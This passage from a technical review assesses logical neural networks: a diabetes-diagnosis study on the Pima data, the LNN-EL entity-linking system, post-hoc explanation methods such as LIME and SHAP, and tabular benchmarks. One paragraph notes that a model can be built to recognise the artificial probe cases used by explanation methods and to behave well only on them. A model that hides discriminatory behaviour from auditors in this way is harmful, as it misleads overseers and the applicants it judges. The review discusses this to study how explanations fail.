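| Blood pressure | 35 | 4.6% |
| BMI | 11 | 1.4% |
| Glucose | 5 | 0.7% |

They replaced each missing value with the feature's median. Lu and colleagues do not mention missing values, and their medians include the zeros, so their median insulin of 30.5 is not a typical reading. Only 10 of the 394 women with a recorded insulin value are below it. The National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases gives a mean of 79.8 over all 768 women, and dividing the same total by the 394 with readings gives about 156.

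Four of the five rules contain an insulin condition, and the comprehensive rule contains two. For nearly half of the women, "insulin is above θ" is false only because the file has no insulin reading for them. Their scaled value is 0, so TL returns 0 for any θ and the gradient for θ is also 0. The model therefore learns the insulin threshold only from the remaining patients but applies it to everyone.

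With TL, a missing insulin test does limited damage to an individual score. At θ = 0.5, a woman with an insulin of 156 has a truth value of 0.08, so a missing test lowers her score by 0.08 times the weight. A proper threshold would do far more damage. With the steep sigmoid σ(20(f − θ)) and θ at 0.15, or 127 units, her truth value would be 0.67 if she were tested and 0.05 if she weren't, so the missing test could decide the prediction.

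The zeros also stretch the scales. The lowest recorded glucose is 44 and the lowest BMI is 18.2. Here is what θ = 0.5 means with and without the false minimum:

| Feature | With zeros as readings | With the lowest real reading | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | 99.5 | 121.5 | 117 |
| BMI | 33.6 | 42.7 | 32 |

Five missing values are enough to move the midpoint of the glucose scale from above the median to below it, so any argument that depends on which side of the median θ falls is rather fragile. The corrected threshold cannot be determined from the table, because retraining on the corrected scale would also change θ.

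### The learned weights and thresholds

Lu and colleagues draw the multi-pathway and comprehensive models as trees, with a learned threshold under each feature and a weight on each connection. The drawings leave out the biases, and the paper does not report the truth level or any slack, so readers cannot calculate a patient's score from the drawings.

Every weight in the two drawings is below 1. The constraints a few pages earlier don't allow this at any usable truth level, so either the drawings show rescaled weights or training relaxed the constraints. The family–insulin result already suggested that training relaxed them.

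The first of the researchers' three conclusions is that glucose and BMI have large weights in both models, in line with medical knowledge. This is probably true of the data. In the logistic regression from *Optimizing diabetes classification with a machine learning-based framework*, glucose has by far the strongest evidence, with a Wald statistic (the squared ratio of a coefficient to its standard error) of 90. BMI has 27, pregnancies 15 and family history 9, while blood pressure, insulin and skin fold are all at or below about 1. Unlike the regression coefficients, though, the LNN weights have no standard errors. They come from one training run, and nothing shows how much they would change in another.

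The second claim, that even modest elevations count, rests on glucose and BMI thresholds that are often below the medians. Apart from the problem with zeros, the starting value alone could produce such thresholds. If training starts every θ at 0.5, a common choice, the glucose threshold begins below the median, and TL's weak gradient may hardly move it. The paper does not report the starting values, so this is only a possibility, but comparing θ before and after training would have shown whether it happened.

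Third, Lu and colleagues suggest that stricter thresholds make up for having fewer conditions. The larger AND in the comprehensive model has four conditions, compared with six in the multi-pathway model, and its thresholds are higher. But this is only one comparison between two models, and with TL the weights and biases can offset a higher threshold, so the difference may mean nothing.

The drawings can be tested as ordinary rules by converting each θ to clinical units and using it as a hard cut-off. The multi-pathway rule then flags 10 of the 768 women and the comprehensive rule flags 11, whereas the trained networks flagged 41 and 33, respectively, in the test set alone. (The counts of 10 and 11 are calculated directly from the drawn thresholds and the original data.) The networks therefore do not follow the rule a doctor would understand from "glucose is above θ₁ AND insulin is above θ₂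 AND ...".

The paper also suggests that learned thresholds could adapt diagnosis to different populations and make it fairer. It does not test this, and all 768 patients are women from one community.

### Other results on the same data

This dataset has been a benchmark for decades, so it is easy to tell whether a score is good. In 1988 its first users trained ADAP, an early perceptron-like program, on 576 of the women. On the other 192, it correctly identified 76% of those with diabetes and 76% of those without. *Pima Indians Diabetes Database* (John, 1994) lists results from StatLog, a large comparison of classifiers, under 12-fold cross-validation. Sirocchi and Montagna used ten folds, with a separate inner loop to tune each model.

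| Source | Model | Testing | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | Logistic discrimination | 12-fold | 77.7 |
| John | Linear discriminant | 12-fold | 77.5 |
| John | CART decision tree | 12-fold | 74.5 |
| Sirocchi and Montagna | Random forest | 10-fold | 77.2 |
| Sirocchi and Montagna | Logistic regression | 10-fold | 75.1 |
| Sirocchi and Montagna | Neural network | 10-fold | 73.8 |
| Sirocchi and Montagna | Untrained clinical rule | No training | 76.4 |
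| Lu and colleagues | Best LNNs | One split | 80.5 |

The best cross-validated score in this table has barely changed over three decades of work. The baselines in the LNN study, at 71% to 77%, are similar to the other scores, which is a reason to trust them. The 80.5% is higher than the rest and is the only score that depends on one random split. Cross-validation would probably bring it closer to the others.

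The untrained rule uses the same two features as the glucose–BMI model. It predicts diabetes if BMI is at least 30 and glucose is at least 126, and no diabetes otherwise. (A second rule, for women with low values of both, doesn't change the yes-or-no predictions.) The untrained rule found 57% of the cases with a precision of 71%, for an F1 of 63%. The trained LNN found 36% with a precision of 77%, for an F1 of 49%. The two were not tested on the same set of patients, and a lower cut-off on the LNN's score would close much of the gap. Still, two thresholds from public health guidelines did at least as well as the LNN's two learned thresholds, two learned weights and learned bias.

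The main limit seems to be the features. When Sirocchi and Montagna looked at the diabetic women whom the clinical rule misses, only the decision tree found more than half of them, but it made more mistakes elsewhere. They suspect that the eight measurements don't contain enough information to identify the rest, in which case a better gate would not help.

### Replication and later work

Lu and colleagues do not link to any code, and their study appears not to have been independently replicated. They planned to move on to larger datasets and other diseases. Later work on logical rules for diagnosis has mostly used other designs, so their study remains the main evidence on how LNNs perform at this task.

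Sirocchi and Montagna also ran the closest related experiment on the same women, in which they built the two clinical rules into other models. In a neural network, the rules raised recall from 74.6% to 78.3% and accuracy from 75.2% to 75.9%. In a decision tree, they raised recall by about one point but lowered accuracy from 72.1% to 67.6%. Adding four more rules extracted from a trained network gave lower recall than adding the best one alone. Expert rules can evidently help on this dataset, but the benefit depends on the model they are built into.

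In a July 2026 workshop paper, *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie instead took their rules from a trained network. They trained an ordinary network on a different diabetes dataset, had a decision tree imitate it, and turned the tree into 31 rules. They then built a new network from those rules, using multiplication for AND. The original network was 77% accurate and the 31 rules 72%. Removing three of the rules raised this to about 73%, and a version with only eight rules did equally well, so the readable versions were still about four percentage points less accurate than the original. The cut-offs in these rules are hard comparisons that gradient descent cannot adjust, so a condition such as "BMI is above 30" can be read literally.

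## Comparison with opaque and with simpler transparent models

The diabetes study tested its LNNs on only 154 patients, too few to show whether the LNNs beat standard classifiers. In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tested a system called LNN-EL on about 3,700 cases and compared it with other models, including a logistic regression on the same features and a large neural network. LNN-EL ranks candidates instead of diagnosing patients, but it uses the same gates and smooth threshold function, TL.

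### Matching names to database entries

Entity linking means matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. The question "Who composed soundtrack of Cameron's Titanic?" contains two such names. For each name, a lookup service fetches up to 100 candidates from DBpedia, a public database of facts, and the system picks the candidate with the highest score. In Jiang and colleagues' example, matching by spelling alone would wrongly select the ship, which has a similarity of 1.0 with the name "Titanic", over the 1997 film, which has a similarity of only 0.4.

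An expert wrote three rules for judging a candidate:

- **Name:** the spelling or meaning is similar AND the entry is prominent.
- **Context:** the same two conditions AND the other names in the question match the entry's description.
- **Type:** the same two conditions AND the entry is the right kind of thing, such as a person.

"Similar" is an OR of four similarity measures, each with its own threshold. Prominence is the number of other entries that link to a given entry. A final OR combines the three rules. Training determines the thresholds, weights and biases.

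The three datasets consist of short questions. LC-QuAD has 4,000 for training and 1,000 for testing, QALD-9 has 408 and 150, and WebQSP has 2,974 and 1,603.

### The 2021 scores

The table gives F1 scores on the test questions. BLINK is a neural model trained on all of Wikipedia. It was the best published system at the time, and Jiang and colleagues used it without further training.

| Model | LC-QuAD | QALD-9 | WebQSP |
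|---|---|---|---|
| Rules with hand-set numbers | 80.0 | 78.2 | 75.5 |
| Learned thresholds, product AND | 86.6 | 83.1 | 82.6 |
| Logistic regression | 86.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 |
| LNN-EL | 87.6 | 88.5 | 85.1 |
| BLINK | 87.0 | 89.1 | 92.1 |
| Logistic regression with BLINK's score | 90.4 | 88.9 | 89.3 |
| LNN-EL with BLINK's score | 90.2 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| LNN-EL with the scores of BLINK and Box | 91.0 | 91.4 | 92.1 |

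LNN-EL beat logistic regression by 0.7 points on LC-QuAD, 3.8 on QALD-9 and 1.7 on WebQSP. The QALD-9 lead is the largest but also the least certain, because the test set has only 174 names to link. A lead of 3.8 points is about seven names, and each score has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. Still, QALD-9 has by far the least training data, and expert-written rules should help most when data is scarce.

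Jiang and colleagues credit the LNN's lead over logistic regression to the richer models that AND and OR allow. The second row of the table complicates this explanation, because the product version, which has the rules and learned thresholds but no learned weights, scores below logistic regression on all three datasets. Logistic regression has learned weights but no logical rules. The LNN has both and did better than either model.

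The choice of rules also affected the score. On LC-QuAD, the context rule alone scored 86.9, the same as logistic regression. Adding the name rule raised this to 88.0, but then adding the type rule lowered it to 87.6. The published system kept the type rule to match the hand-tuned version. Dropping it would have raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with the LNN's 0.7-point lead over logistic regression.

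### An opaque model inside a readable rule

The best variants of LNN-EL use scores from opaque models as inputs. One extra rule requires a similar name AND a high BLINK score. Another uses Box, a neural model that considers all the names in a question together, so "Cameron" helps identify the film.

LNN-EL with both scores beat BLINK by 4.0 points on LC-QuAD and 2.2 on QALD-9. Its lead on WebQSP was 0.02 points, less than one name out of 1,798.

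When both models were given BLINK's score as a feature, logistic regression did slightly better than the LNN on LC-QuAD. On the other two datasets, it scored below BLINK alone, by 2.8 points on WebQSP, while the LNN scored above BLINK. This is probably the study's best evidence for the gates, because the LNN used a strong feature without letting weaker ones lower its score. The inputs don't need to be strong for the combination to help. On WebQSP, a simpler neural model scored 82.2 alone and LNN-EL scored 85.1, but together they reached 91.7.

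The full system's gates take about 0.01 seconds per question, while collecting the candidates and computing their features takes 20 to 33 seconds. The system has 72 learned parameters, not counting those of the networks inside BLINK and Box. A reader can see how much BLINK's score counts towards choosing the film over the ship, but not why BLINK scored the film higher.

Jiang and colleagues give one example of the weights helping a person improve the model. On WebQSP, adding Box lowered F1 from 92.3 to 92.1. The branch containing Box had a weight of only 0.26, which also reduced the influence of its useful features. Without Box, the branch's weight rose to 0.42. They conclude that drawings showing these weights can help a designer choose features.

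The example is weaker than it looks because the two models differ only in the Box rule, so the drop in F1 was already enough to identify the harmful feature. The same comparison would work with an opaque model. The weights do suggest how Box lowered F1, but the difference is about four names out of 1,798, and Box improved the scores on the other two datasets.

### Transfer to new questions

To test whether the learned rules generalize to new datasets, Jiang and colleagues trained the basic LNN-EL on one dataset and tested it on the other two without retraining. They did the same with logistic regression.

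| Trained on | Tested on | LNN-EL | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC-QuAD | QALD-9 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| LC-QuAD | WebQSP | 78.9 | 76.7 |
| QALD-9 | LC-QuAD | 85.6 | 87.1 |
| QALD-9 | WebQSP | 83.1 | 80.0 |
| WebQSP | LC-QuAD | 81.0 | 83.4 |
| WebQSP | QALD-9 | 87.3 | 86.8 |

LNN-EL beat logistic regression in four of the six comparisons and lost both tests on LC-QuAD. Jiang and colleagues call its transfer superior, but its average of 83.7 is too close to logistic regression's 83.1 to show that logical structure transfers better than a weighted sum. With only 408 training questions from QALD-9, LNN-EL came within about two points of an LNN trained on WebQSP itself, which is impressive. BLINK, which did not use any of the three training sets, beat LNN-EL in all six tests and logistic regression in five.

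### Explaining an opaque model after training

Users of an opaque classifier can still get an explanation by applying a separate method to the trained model. The two best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both produce a number for each feature, so their output can look much like a list of LNN weights.

LIME explains one prediction at a time. It creates many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. Copies close to the original count for more. The coefficients of the simple model are the explanation.

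The fitted line depends on how far the copies spread. In the worked glucose-and-BMI gate, with BMI kept fully true, the output is 0 until the truth value for glucose reaches 0.53, then rises with a slope of 3, and is 1 from 0.87 onwards. A straight line fitted to evenly spread glucose values has a slope of 3 between 0.6 and 0.8, 0 between 0.1 and 0.5, and 1.2 over the whole range from 0 to 1. Each line fairly summarizes part of the gate, but none shows where the output starts and stops changing.

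SHAP reports Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the score over every order in which the features can be switched from their reference values to the patient's. In the earlier example, the patient with truth values of 0.9 and 0.6 scores 0.5, and the reference patient, with 0.7 on both, scores 0.05.

| Order | Effect of glucose | Effect of BMI |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose first | +0.60 | −0.15 |
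| BMI first | +0.50 | −0.05 |
| Average | +0.55 | −0.10 |

The two orders give different results because changing BMI first takes the gate's value below 0, where it is clipped to 0. The gate's own formula gives contributions of +0.60 and −0.15. SHAP's numbers also add up to the right total, but they mix the effect of the weights with the effect of clipping. In practice, SHAP also averages over many reference patients.

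The number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature, from 256 for eight features to over a billion for 30, so SHAP often has to estimate its values from a sample. Tree models are an exception because the Tree-SHAP algorithm calculates exact SHAP values efficiently, even for large collections of trees (*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures*, 2026). But exact values for one patient's eight features don't describe how a model with hundreds of trees would classify the next patient.

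### Where these explanations fail

An LNN's formula is the model, so anyone with the thresholds, weights and biases can calculate the score for any patient and get the same answer as the computer. Unlike the formula, explanations from LIME and SHAP can be wrong about the model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) warns that these explanations may not match the model's reasoning, and recommends models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions.

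Carrow and colleagues list two more specific failures reported in earlier research. First, LIME and some versions of SHAP run the model on artificial cases, so a dishonest developer can build a model that recognises those cases and behaves well only on them. A lender's model could then discriminate against real applicants while its explanations looked harmless. Second, LIME and SHAP can both fail to explain neural networks and even additive models, where the correct contribution of each feature is known.

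But explanations added after training sometimes do well. Carrow and colleagues perturbed one feature at a time, measured how much a model's AUC changed, and checked whether the explanation had ranked the features in the same order. Their own network of LNN-style gates had a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 is perfect), and SHAP applied to a random forest had 0.79. SHAP did better on a second version of the measure, which also accounts for the size of the changes, but it took about 6,000 seconds, compared with 270 for the network.

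Readers of an LNN who see only "glucose is high AND BMI is high" are also using an approximation of the gate. The crisp versions of the two best diabetes models flagged far fewer women than the networks did.

Combining logic with a neural network does not guarantee a readable model either. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, graded 191 such studies by how much of the model a person can follow. They placed 74 in the lowest of five categories and 110 in the next, leaving seven in the top three. They call the gains in explainability "less evident than imagined". The usual problem is an unreadable layer of numbers between the network and the logic. LNNs avoid it as long as their inputs are ordinary measurements, but LNN-EL has it when it uses BLINK's score as an input.

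### Accuracy on tabular data in 2025 and 2026

If opaque models were much more accurate, many users would accept an imperfect explanation. The difference in accuracy tends to be smallest on tabular data, which has one row per case and one column per feature.

The top opaque models are boosted trees and tabular foundation models. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. Tabular foundation models are large neural networks trained in advance on many tables. They take the training cases as input and predict new ones without further training. *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark, found that boosted trees were still strong, other neural networks matched them when given enough computing time, and foundation models led on smaller datasets. By September 2026, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2 were the leading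 foundation models on TabArena, according to *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026).

The main transparent rival is the generalised additive model. It learns a separate curve for each feature and adds them up:

score = b + f₁(glucose) + f₂(BMI) + f₃(age) + …

A reader can plot each curve and see, for instance, the glucose level at which risk starts to rise. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) builds these curves from small trees and adds terms for selected pairs of features.

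*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares how well ten classifiers identify people who have ever had a heart attack, using a US health survey of 442,067 people. The table gives the AUC of six of the classifiers with three sets of features.

| Model | All 39 features | 37 features | 15 self-reported features |
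|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.819 |
| Random forest | 0.891 | 0.841 | 0.818 |
| EBM | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.823 |
| XGBoost | 0.893 | 0.843 | 0.822 |
| CatBoost | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.893 | 0.844 | 0.822 |

The second column leaves out two features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which often result from the illness that the model is supposed to detect. Removing them lowered every model's score by about 0.05, more than ten times the difference between the best and worst models. The EBM was within 0.001 of the best model, and logistic regression was less than 0.004 behind it. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL needed over 19 minutes.

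This result comes from one dataset, but broader comparisons support it. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more features, though their advantage shrank over time. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes a test of seven additive models, two simpler transparent models and five opaque ones on 20 datasets. The results also challenged the idea that transparent models have to be less accurate.

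*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* notes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on complicated combinations of features. Other transparent designs may do better in such cases, but they do not always match boosted trees. *XNNTab* (2025), an interpretable neural network, matched XGBoost on two datasets and came slightly below it on three.

Very short rule sets lose more performance, depending on the data. Perreault and colleagues' tests included optimal decision diagrams, a compact relative of decision trees. On kidney disease, three rules with fewer than two conditions each had an F1 of 97.7, compared with 99.0 for XGBoost. On wine, about four rules scored 95.9 against XGBoost's 98.2. On income, about six rules scored 60.5 against 70.5.

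No single transparent method is best on every dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared seven transparent classifiers on 79 datasets. The EBM had a slight lead, naive Bayes did badly, and the others' results overlapped too much to give a stable ranking. Dataset properties, such as size or how well one feature separates the classes, did not reliably predict which method would do best, so it makes sense to try several.

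### How LNNs fit into this comparison

These benchmarks do not include LNNs. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists EBMs and logistic regression among the TabArena methods, but no LNN. Billa and colleagues didn't include one either. They chose methods with stable, well-maintained software, and IBM's dormant LNN library would probably not meet that standard.

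The diabetes study did not compare its LNNs with boosted trees, foundation models or additive models. Its dataset has only 768 patients, and foundation models now do best on small datasets like this, so a new test should include a foundation model.

The closest substitute is the network of Carrow and colleagues, which uses modified LNN gates and finds its own rules. Its average AUC was almost the same as XGBoost's, but it beat XGBoost on five datasets, lost on 11 and tied on six. Neural additive models beat it on 20 of the 22 datasets. This suggests that LNNs may also do worse than neural additive models, but the evidence is indirect because an LNN with a good expert rule starts with information that this network has to discover.

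There is also a mathematical reason to use additive models as the main comparison. An AND gate on thresholded features starts from its bias and subtracts one penalty per feature:

β − w₁(1 − σ(k(f₁ − θ₁))) − w₂(1 − σ(k(f₂ − θ₂))) − …

Each penalty depends on only one feature, so before clipping the gate is an additive model whose curves all have the same S shape. Clipping does not change which patients fall above a cut-off between 0 and 1. An additive model with unrestricted curves can therefore make every yes-or-no prediction that a single LNN gate can make, and the same is true for an OR gate. The additive model can also learn that a low or middle reading is dangerous without anyone writing a NOT into the rule.

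A single gate can still outperform a more flexible model when there is little data, because it has fewer ways to fit noise. An LNN needs several gates to represent something that an additive model cannot, such as "(glucose AND BMI) OR (age AND family history)". The pair terms in an EBM can capture some of these combinations too. A fair test of an LNN's logic would therefore compare an OR of ANDs with an EBM that has pair terms, using the same patients and features.

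### Whether people benefit from seeing the model

Controlled experiments give mixed support for the idea that people who can read a model will predict its behaviour, catch its mistakes and trust it when it is right. The usual argument for transparent models assumes that they will.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how people estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its estimates. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the coefficients did not make people follow the model more closely, and it made them worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers overloaded them.

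*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) found that rules had a similar effect when people received advice for managing diabetes. Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system, but also made them more likely to follow its wrong advice. They did not lead to better decisions than advice with no explanation.

Neither experiment used an LNN, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply. The first suggests that size matters, and even a modest LNN has a lot to read. The multi-pathway diabetes model has eight thresholds, ten weights and three biases, and a reader needs all 21 to calculate a score. For LNN-EL, the only evidence that people benefit is the example about Box, from LNN-EL's own designers.

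Zhang and Sheng distinguish between explaining a model's mechanism to the people who build it and explaining what its output means to the people who use it. LNNs are well suited to the first. A developer can check whether a gate still obeys its constraints, or whether a threshold has drifted outside the range seen in real patients. A doctor with five minutes for an appointment may be better served by seeing the two or three readings that would change the prediction.

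Developers can also change a transparent model by hand. In the heart attack study, with one cut-off for everyone, the EBM detected a smaller share of the women who had had heart attacks than of the men, by 12.8 percentage points on average. Bin Tareaf and colleagues first deleted every term that involved sex, but a gap of 4.3 points remained because other features carried some of the same information. When they also adjusted the starting score for each sex, the gap fell to 1.0 point.

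Someone could edit an LNN in the same way, by changing a weight or a threshold and checking the effect. But the repair did not require a readable model. Using a separate cut-off for each sex reduced the EBM's gap to 1.3 points and worked about as well on XGBoost, which is opaque. The EBM did make it easier to see why deleting sex was not enough, because its pair terms linked sex with age, general health and smoking.
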